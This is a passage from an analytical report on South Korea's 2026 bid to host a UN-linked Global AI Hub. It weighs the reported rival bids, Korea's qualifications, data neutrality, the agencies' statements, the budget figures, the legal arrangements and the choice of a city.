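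The account contains no figures or dates and does not identify the agencies that received the offers. The officials gave it a week before nationwide local elections, when the governing party would have welcomed a story about beating richer rivals. No rival government or UN agency is known to have confirmed it. In its short notice of the hub's launch event in May, ITU mentions South Korea and the UN partners but no other candidates.

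The United States also seems unlikely to have made a large offer to pay for a UN AI platform, because it had stopped paying most of its UN dues, was leaving dozens of international bodies and opposed UN control of AI. American officials may have argued for keeping some UN technology work in New York, and the Koreans may have counted that as a rival bid, but this is a guess.

China wanted to host a different global AI institution, WAICO. President Xi Jinping pressed for it at the Gyeongju summit, according to TechInformed. China may also have bid for the Korean hub, but it seems at least as likely that Korean officials were describing a general race to attract AI institutions, in which each country had its own project.

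Switzerland is the most believable rival, since it would have wanted to keep AI work in Geneva. Yet a day after the signing, Kim Min-seok asked the Swiss president to take an interest in the hub, and Digital Watch describes the talks as a Korean search for support. Governments do sometimes seek support from a rival they have just beaten, but Asia Business Daily also reports that the Swiss president had called the Korean plan innovative, as had the UN Secretary-General and senior White House officials. That praise would be surprising if Switzerland and the United States had been trying to outspend South Korea.

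For Japan, the UAE and India, the newspaper offers only their names.

The hub was still a new Korean proposal in March, so it is also unclear what the other six countries had been bidding for. Perhaps agencies that heard the Korean plan mentioned it to other governments, which then made counter-offers. That would be normal for an organisation short of money, and there would be letters and records of meetings in at least some of the six capitals. Until some of that evidence appears, it is safer to say that South Korea faced some competition than that it won a bidding contest.

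### If rivals offered more, why did Korea win?

If the officials' account is accurate, the agencies passed over larger offers, which suggests they weren't simply choosing the most money. The officials drew this conclusion themselves and credited their two-stage plan.

A shortage of money could still have mattered, because money is worth more to an agency that can choose how to spend it. In a hypothetical case, one government offers $100 million, with $80 million for a building and the rest for projects the government selects. Another offers $40 million for engineers and computing that any agency can use. An agency with half-empty offices would sensibly prefer the $40 million. Reliability matters too, and a promise from Washington would have been worth little in 2026 to an agency still waiting for its last American payment.

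The agencies may also not have had to turn anyone down. The published accounts of the letter include no requirement that signatories work only with South Korea, and the UNDP already ran an AI hub with Italy when it signed. An agency could have welcomed the Korean offer in March and a Japanese one in April, in which case Korea's smaller bid would not have had to beat larger ones. Korea's offer was also only an opening one, since the government was still deciding in May what to include in the next year's budget.

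A May interview in ZDNet Korea, Lee Na-yeon's *오혜연 "글로벌 AI 협력, 한국이 의제 주도권 잡을 때"* (2026), weakens the claim that Korea won because of its plan. In it, Oh Hye-yeon, a KAIST professor who leads the global cooperation group on the National AI Strategy Committee, said that what went into a hub mattered more than having won it. Her group was still considering which agenda Korea should bring to the UN-linked hub and to the APEC centre, and planned to do this in the second half of the year. The task force may have had a fuller plan than the committee did. But if a government advisory group was still working out what the hub should contain, the plan that impressed the agencies in March was probably an outline.

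### Hosting the Green Climate Fund

South Korea's best qualification is its experience hosting international organisations. The Green Climate Fund has had its headquarters in Songdo since 2013. Other organisations followed or were already there, including a regional office of the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific. When Incheon's city government called a meeting about the AI hub, it invited representatives of 15 international organisations based in Songdo, according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives*.

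Officials in Incheon have already dealt with visas for foreign staff, school places for their children, tax exemptions and the legal status of an organisation that Korean courts cannot treat like a company. Breeze in Busan argues that such routine matters decide whether an institution finds its host reliable or exhausting, and that the fund's headquarters agreement should be a template for the hub.

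The fund is also an example of a documented hosting contest. Governments agreed in 2010 to create it, six countries openly applied to host it, and its board chose Songdo in 2012. Switzerland was one of the losing candidates, so South Korea had already won an institution that could have gone to Geneva.

| | Green Climate Fund | Global AI Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Governments at the UN climate talks | South Korea |
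| Who decides on the host | The fund's board | Each agency, for its own participation |
| Rival candidates | Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland and Switzerland | Six countries, according to Korean officials |
| What the host supplies | Mainly offices, legal status and some running costs | Probably engineers and computing as well |
| What the institution handles | Money for climate projects | Possibly data about patients, workers and migrants |

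The climate fund in Songdo is good evidence that South Korea can look after international staff but, as the last two rows show, much weaker evidence that agencies would put sensitive records there. South Korea houses the fund but does not supply the people who decide where the money goes. At the AI hub, Koreans might build the software and run the computers, and the agencies would have to trust them with information that the climate fund never needed to collect.

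Distance is still a problem despite the precedent. In winter, 9 a.m. in Geneva is 5 p.m. in Seoul, so colleagues in the two cities share almost no working hours. An engineer in Songdo who needed someone at the WHO to explain a dataset would often have to wait until the next day.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. Breeze in Busan reports that the law sets up bodies to oversee AI policy, defines the state's responsibilities, and supports research and testing. The outlet sees the law as evidence of long-term planning for AI, but doubts that a national law alone can win the trust of international institutions.

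Another reason to discount the AI Basic Act is that it might apply to the hub's Korean contractors but not to the hub, since international organisations normally negotiate immunity from much of the host country's law. An agency would learn more from the draft headquarters agreement than from the Act. The Act also does little to distinguish South Korea from Japan, which passed its own AI law in 2025.

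### Chips, computing and engineers

South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, which every AI data centre needs. It is much weaker in "system" chips, which do the calculations. The AI action plan puts the country's share of the world market for them at about 3% and aims for 10% by 2030. The government had planned to acquire at least 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, by 2030, and the action plan moves that deadline to the end of 2028. According to the plan, the country would still fall short of what it needs to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

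South Korea's position in AI models is similar. Kwon Bo-kyung's *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (2026), a report for the POSCO Research Institute, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which counted five notable models from South Korea. That is a respectable number for a country of its size, but far below the totals for the United States and China.

UN agencies mostly want to adapt existing models and connect their own data, which takes only a few dozen good engineers and a small fraction of 50,000 processors. South Korea can easily provide both, but so could most of the reported rivals, and the two largest could provide far more. Industrial strength therefore explains why South Korea was an acceptable host, but not why it was preferable to Japan.

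### The "AI basic society"

The action plan includes some practical measures for the "AI basic society", an idea that Cha's office considered very close to the UN's philosophy. The government wants a welfare system that does not wait for people to apply for benefits, and plans to use AI in emergency care and remote medicine. According to the OECD's AI policy database, South Korea also has a Digital Inclusion Act, which requires the government to assess and improve digital services so that older people, people with disabilities and others can use them. The UNDP and the WHO advise governments on problems like these, so Korean experience could be useful to them.

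The president's office has claimed international backing for the idea. It said the APEC initiative reflected the "Basic AI Society", according to Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*. The phrase does not appear in the text the leaders adopted, although they called for a society "where everyone benefits from technological advancements".

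Almost any government would endorse the idea that AI should benefit everyone. Chinese President Xi Jinping used the Gyeongju summit to call AI a "public good for the international community", and the ITU's Secretary-General praised the Korean hub in May as a way to make AI serve everyone. Shared language makes cooperation easier to announce, but it could not have helped an agency choose between South Korea and China, because both used it.

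### From aid recipient to donor

South Korea received food aid from the WFP until 1984 and joined the OECD's committee of major aid donors in 2010. Supporters of Korean aid often cite this history, which gives the country credibility with poorer countries. Many officials there would rather hear about development from someone whose country was poor within living memory than from a Swiss or American adviser. The history might also help the six agencies win over their member states, most of which are developing countries.

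But South Korea's experience in those decades was with schools, steel and exports, which is little help in deciding how a ministry with unreliable electricity should use a language model. China also went from receiving WFP food aid to giving it, and India now finances projects in other developing countries. The officials who explained Korea's success to Asia Business Daily did not mention the country's history with aid, so that history may have mattered less in the talks than in speeches.

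South Korea shares each of these qualifications with at least one of its six reported rivals. Japan comes closest to matching all of them. It is rich, technically advanced and a large aid donor, and it already hosts the headquarters of the UN University. The clearest difference is that South Korea's prime minister is known to have spent a week travelling between agencies with a proposal.

### Is South Korea neutral enough?

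The officials claim that agencies could share data in South Korea without depending on the United States or China. If they are right, South Korea would have an advantage over both, since UN agencies have good reasons not to choose between them.

The obvious objection to choosing South Korea is its alliance with the United States, including its membership of Pax Silica. Breeze in Busan advises Korean officials not to claim neutrality, because other governments would find the claim disingenuous.

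South Korea's alliance with the United States does not in itself rule it out as a host. The UNDP is based in New York, and the WFP is based in Rome, the capital of another American ally. Agencies can work in such places because host agreements protect their staff and archives, and because their member states have accepted the arrangement. Breeze in Busan defends the Korean bid on similar grounds, arguing that a host needs to be predictable, legally clear and careful to keep its own strategic interests out of the institution's work. South Korea could meet that standard by giving the hub a clear multilateral mandate, publishing the legal terms and opening the programmes to a wide range of countries.

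This is a better argument than neutrality, but it does not address the officials' narrower claim about data. Storing records in Korea would not make an agency independent of American technology. Under a 2018 law, American authorities can order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad. If the hub rented servers from one of those companies, that could include files stored in Songdo. The agency might claim immunity, but it would have to do so in an American court.

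American control over AI models is a separate risk, and South Korea's own government is worried about it. In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, warned that controls on the most advanced models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, The Korea Times). He wanted South Korea to keep building its own AI for this reason, but he also called for a review of the national project to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose system, to see whether it could still narrow the gap with the leaders.

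A decision in Washington could therefore cut the hub off from any restricted American models it relied on. The hub could reduce that risk by running Korean models, or downloadable ones from any country, on computers it controlled. The agencies could do this in Geneva too. South Korea's advantage would be engineers and chip makers who could build such a system, and perhaps a government willing to pay for it. The officials' claim could become true if the hub were designed this way, but locating it in Korea would not be enough to make the claim true.

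South Korea's location is a problem for some agencies because of their work in North Korea. The two countries have never signed a peace treaty, and the WFP has worked in the North since the 1990s. Keeping records of that work on a South Korean platform would likely give the North a reason to refuse cooperation. The WFP could store those files elsewhere, but agencies would want control over each dataset for this reason, instead of moving everything to a single place.

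South Korea has some record of working with both the United States and China. In 2025 it chaired the APEC meeting at which both countries accepted a common text on AI, despite a much worse political climate than in 2019, when their leaders had welcomed a set of AI principles at the G20 summit in Osaka. Because of that earlier summit, the president's office overstated the case when it called the APEC initiative the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both countries. Both accepted the 2025 text partly because it committed them to little. Many of the measures are voluntary, and the leaders acknowledged their different approaches to AI policy. A hub for training and field projects could probably operate with that level of agreement.

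### What South Korea hopes to gain

The hub serves a stated goal of the Korean government. One of the three pillars of its AI action plan is to contribute to a "global AI basic society", and under it the government wants to lead international alliances on AI technology and rules, starting with APEC and moving on to the UN. In September 2026 President Lee told the General Assembly that he wanted to make South Korea a global AI hub. In the same speech he proposed a coalition of "constructive contributor" countries that would work on problems such as energy supply while respecting the existing international order, according to Choi Ki-chang (2026) in ETNews' *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안*. Hosting UN agencies would give South Korea a visible example of the role it wants.

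The hub would also help South Korea cope with its limited resources for AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a study that KAIST (2026) announced in January, describes the country as an "AI bridge power", meaning one with strong research and digital infrastructure but too few resources to build the largest AI systems by itself. The study, which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, proposes that such countries share computing, data and talent in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Oh Hye-yeon similarly told Lee Na-yeon that Korea should lead middle powers such as Singapore and Japan in assembling a complete set of AI technologies, instead of trying to supply every part itself. A hub for UN agencies would not train the most advanced models, but it could make South Korea a natural meeting place for countries that want to cooperate.

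The action plan also calls for a strategy to export Korean AI as a full package, drawing on the country's strengths in manufacturing, culture and medicine. Lee said in San Francisco in July 2026 that South Korea would become a global hub that helped expand the AI market worldwide, according to the president's office. He spoke of creating new AI markets through partnerships with other countries, not only technologically advanced ones.

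Korean companies could win contracts through the development banks. Finance minister Koo Yun-cheol has proposed linking the hub to a second hub, run with multilateral development banks, that would provide financial support, Digital Today reported. For example, a Korean company might build a crop-forecasting system for the WFP at the first hub, and a development bank might then lend a government the money to adopt it. The company would already have a working product and a UN agency as a reference, which few competitors could match.

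Standards could bring a similar benefit. Oh said South Korea was prioritizing standards for "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the world, because international rules were still unsettled and the country that proposed the best standard first would have an advantage. The hub might bring Korean engineers into regular contact with ITU staff, although the ITU's members would still decide which standards to adopt.

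The campaign has also brought political credit at home. In April 2026, a month after the letter, Lee gave Cha a plaque for his contribution to policies on the AI basic society. It was still far too early to judge whether the hub worked.

A host with this much to gain is likely to stay interested, which matters to agencies that have seen other donors leave. It also has a motive to steer work towards its own companies. In October Koo promised that South Korea would help build a global AI basic society that left no country behind, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). The agencies could test that promise in the headquarters negotiations by asking for open tenders, so that a Kenyan or Indian company could compete for the hub's contracts on the same terms as a Korean one.

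## What have the agencies themselves said and committed?

The agencies have mainly described the hub as a way to spread the benefits of AI more fairly and to protect jobs. None of the six is known to have cited a shortage of money or AI staff as its reason for taking part. By early December 2026, they had promised to cooperate and to help write a plan, and all known funding for the project came from South Korea.

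### The declaration in Seoul

On 21 May 2026, nine weeks after the letter of intent, the South Korean government held a ceremony at the Grand Hyatt hotel in Seoul and issued a joint statement with nine international organisations. The nine were the six that had signed the letter, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the refugee agency UNHCR and UNICEF. Five multilateral development banks, which belong to several states and lend for development, also took part: the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank (ADB), the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration.

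The motto was "AI for all, AI to solve global challenges", and Digital Today lists three roles for the hub:

- promoting AI in developing countries through policy and standards, and writing technical standards and guidelines
- helping organisations and countries work together, including by sharing data, AI models and the results of trials
- building AI tools and trying them out on real problems

This role is broader than the service for UN agencies that the prime minister's office described in March. Developing countries now came first. Shared computing, the one service an agency could easily have priced, was not on the list, though the tools might still include it.

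The partners also agreed to draw up a phased plan through working groups and to maintain permanent channels of communication. Digital Today mentions no sum of money, number of staff or deadline. The statement seems to have added partners and a wider purpose to the March letter without committing any agency to more than its officials' time.

Korean reports differ on how many organisations have signed a letter of intent. Lee Hong-seok of the Herald Business wrote in November that the government had signed with nine in the first half of the year. The July column in ETNews reports six signatories in March and nine organisations at the May ceremony, and says the five banks had expressed willingness to take part. The three newcomers may have signed something later, but the Herald Business is at least as likely to have merged the two events.

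A photograph in Park Jong-jin's article on the site shows the heads of the ILO, IOM, ITU and UNDP, deputies from UNHCR and UNICEF, a director from UNEP, and an assistant executive director from the WFP, Rania Dagash-Kamara. Nobody from the WHO is in the picture, although Digital Today lists it as a participant. If lost American money had been the main attraction, the WFP might have sent someone more senior than the ITU did. But schedules and other business in the region also affect whom agencies send, so I wouldn't rely on this comparison.

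### The reasons they gave

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, warned at the ceremony that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities" and called initiatives like the hub essential if AI is to serve everyone, according to ITU. These remarks would apply equally to AI for Good or the UNDP's hub in Rome, and they don't explain why this hub should be in South Korea.

Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO was more specific when he met Kim Young-hoon, the Korean labour minister, on the day of the ceremony. According to the ministry's account, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era*, Houngbo welcomed Korea's proposal and said that countries had to cooperate to create good jobs and keep the transition to AI centred on people. He also called Korea's use of AI in employment services "an excellent policy case" that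 developing countries could apply. He was due to visit an employment centre in Seoul and try AI job interviews there.

That last remark is the only known reason from an agency head that favours South Korea over other hosts. It is weak evidence, because guests usually praise their hosts and Houngbo was talking about Korean labour offices, not the hub. Still, the ILO advises governments on this kind of service, so he had a professional reason to be interested. The ILO also seems not to have settled its part in the hub by then, because at the same meeting the minister asked Houngbo for the ILO's "active interest and cooperation" in running it.

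Amy Pope of the IOM and Alexander De Croo, the head of the UNDP, gave congratulatory speeches alongside Houngbo and Bogdan-Martin. Digital Today reports that all four promised to contribute their organisations' capabilities to the project, but it gives no reasons from Pope or De Croo. (Its English text mistakenly names De Croo's predecessor, Achim Steiner.) The IOM has listed the hub's functions, but this does not explain its reasons for joining. For the WHO, there is only the Korean account of Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus's support in March. The WFP has given no known public reason.

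Of the three common explanations, the governance gap comes closest to what the agencies have said, but only in the version about poorer countries' access to AI. Neither Bogdan-Martin nor Houngbo is reported to have mentioned a deadlock between Washington and Beijing. Houngbo's praise for Korean employment services has some connection to the claim about expertise, but he admired a government's experience with AI, while that claim is usually about engineers the agencies lack.

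Commentators had said little about the ILO director-general's reasons, which were jobs and Korean public services as a model for other countries. These reasons suit the ILO's mandate so well that they may be what its director-general says about AI everywhere. But an agency can join a project because it touches the agency's ordinary work, and an outsider looking for a crisis would tend to miss reasons of that kind.

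### Why an agency might not mention money

The reported remarks in Seoul don't mention the agencies' finances, though agency heads discuss them in public. Houngbo bluntly described the ILO's losses in 2025, so embarrassment alone doesn't explain the omission.

The occasion partly explains why the agencies did not say they had come because Washington had stopped paying. A director-general who said so to a prime minister's guests would have insulted the host and annoyed the largest donor. The WFP still relied on American donations, and the ILO still hoped to collect unpaid American dues.

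The agencies also had reason to stay silent because they were still negotiating with South Korea over who would pay for what. An agency that admitted it could not afford AI engineers would have weakened its position on all the other terms, such as control of data or the share of Korean staff. It would also have had to explain to its employees why it was planning work in Seoul while cutting posts in Geneva or Rome.

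The agencies had similar incentives to leave out the other reasons. The ITU could hardly announce that it lacked people who understood AI, and no agency gains by discussing the rivalry between two of its most powerful member states.

A speech about fair access to AI is weak evidence of why the agencies turned to South Korea, because an agency head would have given much the same speech whether she wanted money, engineers or a new forum.

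### The development banks have gone further

The World Bank opened an AI and digital knowledge centre in Songdo in December 2025, three months before the agencies signed their letter. Digital Today reports that the centre is already operating. In October 2026, the bank held an AI and digital summit in Seoul, its first outside the United States. Park Soo-hyung reported for ZDNet Korea that Kim Sang-bu, a World Bank vice president, and Bae Kyung-hoon, the Korean science minister, co-chaired the ministers' meeting there.

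The ADB plans a centre of its own in South Korea. On 11 November the government signed an agreement to pay into a trust fund for it, according to Oh Jong-won (2026), in *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정*, a report for the Korean news agency Newspim. The bank keeps money in such a fund separate from its own and spends it on agreed purposes, in this case running the centre and supporting AI projects in developing countries.

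South Korea's commitment to the ADB is the firmest anyone has made in connection with the hub. It doesn't fund the UN agencies' part, though Koo Yun-cheol, the finance minister, wants to link the two. His ministry negotiated with the ADB, while the science ministry is in charge of the hub. The banks' part could easily be operating before the agencies' part has a site.

The banks also make a useful comparison with the agencies. They borrow much of what they lend on financial markets, against capital from their member states, so they depend far less on yearly gifts and dues than the WFP or the ILO. American cuts do little to explain why they would want AI centres in South Korea. Korean money and an interest in AI lending explain it well enough, and the same two attractions could have worked on a UN agency in a year without any budget crisis. (South Korea is a shareholder in all five banks,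 which must have made the invitations easier.)

### What South Korea has budgeted

The only published sum for the hub itself is the 500 million won (less than half a million dollars) that the National Assembly approved in April for choosing a site. The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body for digital policy, are in charge of spending it.

The 2027 budget includes the hub but does not list its amount separately. When the cabinet approved the science ministry's proposal on 1 September, the ministry put the hub under a heading called "AI inclusive society", worth 1.1707 trillion won, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. That total also covers universities, research training and public access to AI.

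Figures for the other programmes narrow it down a little. The heading grew by 196.3 billion won from 2026, as Jang Yu-mi (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액*. Jang also gives the increases for six programmes that appear to belong under it:

| Programme | Increase for 2027 (billion won) |
|---|---|
| Training in combining AI with other fields | 72.6 |
| AI-focused universities | 67.0 |
| Leading young AI researchers | 20.0 |
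| AI services in towns and villages | 17.7 |
| National AI competition | 6.0 |
| Tools for the public to develop AI services | 2.6 |
| Total | 185.9 |

That leaves 10.4 billion won of growth, less than $10 million, for everything else under the heading, including the hub and new graduate schools. The hub could have more if the ministry cut another programme or if another ministry is paying part of the cost. On these figures, though, the 2027 budget looks sufficient to set up an office and start a few projects, but not to build a large campus.

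The National Assembly passed the final budget on 2 December. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국*, gives the science ministry's total as 29.729 trillion won, about 81 billion more than the ministry had proposed, with about 9.4 trillion still going to AI. The hub probably kept its full funding, since the overall changes were so small.

No agency is known to have announced a contribution of its own.

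### Legal status and staff

South Korea and the agencies had not announced a headquarters agreement by early December 2026, and they may not be aiming for a single agreement. In October, Hong Ji-hoo of ZDNet Korea described the hub as broader than a single international organisation and reported that the government was still working to set up an office for it in South Korea.

If the hub is not a separate organisation, another body has to sign its leases and employ its staff. Each agency could open its own office under its own agreement with South Korea, or one agency could act as legal host for the rest, as the WHO does for UNICC, the UN's shared computing centre. A Korean public body could also run the hub and invite agencies in. That would be the quickest arrangement, but agencies would have good reason to keep sensitive records out of a building where Korean law applied as normal.

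Incheon's city government describes the hub as a campus where employees of international organisations would be permanently based (Kim Do-eun, 2026, *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화*). That plan depends on the agencies sending staff, and none has said publicly how many it would send or who would pay them.

If we assume that each of the nine organisations posted two people, and that each post cost $250,000 a year including allowances and travel, the 18 posts would cost $4.5 million a year. South Korea could easily afford that. The ILO, which had stopped recruiting from outside, would find even its $500,000 share awkward to justify.

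South Korea could therefore end up paying for most of the staff. Governments already do this through the UN's junior professional officer scheme, in which a country pays an agency to employ young professionals, usually its own citizens. The agency gets extra staff at almost no cost, and the donor gets its people into the UN. A staff count for the hub could also include posts that aren't new, because some of the agencies, including the UNDP and the IOM, already have offices in South Korea and could move existing employees to the hub.

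### The choice of a city

The science ministry will choose the site through a public call. Kim Do-eun reports that Incheon expects the ministry to invite bids in December 2026, take proposals in January and decide around February 2027. These dates are the city's forecast and could slip.

Incheon, Daejeon and Goyang are competing to host the hub, and a research institute in Gwangju has argued for that city. Incheon cites the international organisations in Songdo and its airport and port, where it wants to test AI systems. About 100 people, including the mayor, members of parliament and representatives of international organisations, gathered there on 30 November to back the bid. Daejeon signed an agreement with 36 local institutions on 16 November, as Lee Kwon-hyung reported in the Herald Business. The city has KAIST and South Korea's largest cluster of public research institutes, and it is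 offering to check whether AI solutions work.

The Daejeon and Songdo bids would suit different kinds of hub. If the agencies mainly need engineers, they should prefer to be near Daejeon's laboratories. Songdo would better suit a hub where officials from many organisations live and meet, because it has the airport and ten years of experience hosting them. The agencies' preference would help show which kind of hub they want, but reports of the selection don't mention them having a vote. The ministry must also consider regional politics, so its choice may reflect South Korea's priorities more than the UN's.

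The target is full operation in 2027. With a site chosen in February, that leaves about ten months to find a building, settle the legal terms and bring in staff. The Green Climate Fund, a single organisation with one headquarters agreement, took about a year to open in Songdo after its board chose the city. An opening ceremony in 2027 is realistic, but a campus with resident teams from nine organisations is unlikely by the end of that year.

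### Cheap steps and costly ones

Everything the agencies are known to have done so far has required little commitment. They signed a non-binding letter, sent representatives to Seoul and agreed to join working groups. Four agency heads made the trip, which was more than courtesy required, but Houngbo, at least, was also due to meet the president, employers and trade unions there.

This conduct is more consistent with polite interest and a mild hope of Korean money than with urgent need. An agency that needed shared AI staff to do its work would have had reason to press for an interim team in borrowed offices, but there is no public sign that any of the six did.

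The agencies could not have posted staff to a hub with no address or legal status. The ILO, the WHO and the ITU work with two-year budgets and had settled their plans for 2026 and 2027 before they signed the letter, so the lack of a budget line for the hub is weak evidence in their case. The WFP plans every year and had four months after the Seoul declaration to prepare its September budget presentation, so the hub's absence from that presentation is stronger evidence.

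The ILO, the WHO and the ITU are due to adopt their budgets for 2028 and 2029 during 2027. Any of them could then ask its member states to pay for posts at the hub, and it would have to explain in writing what the posts were for.
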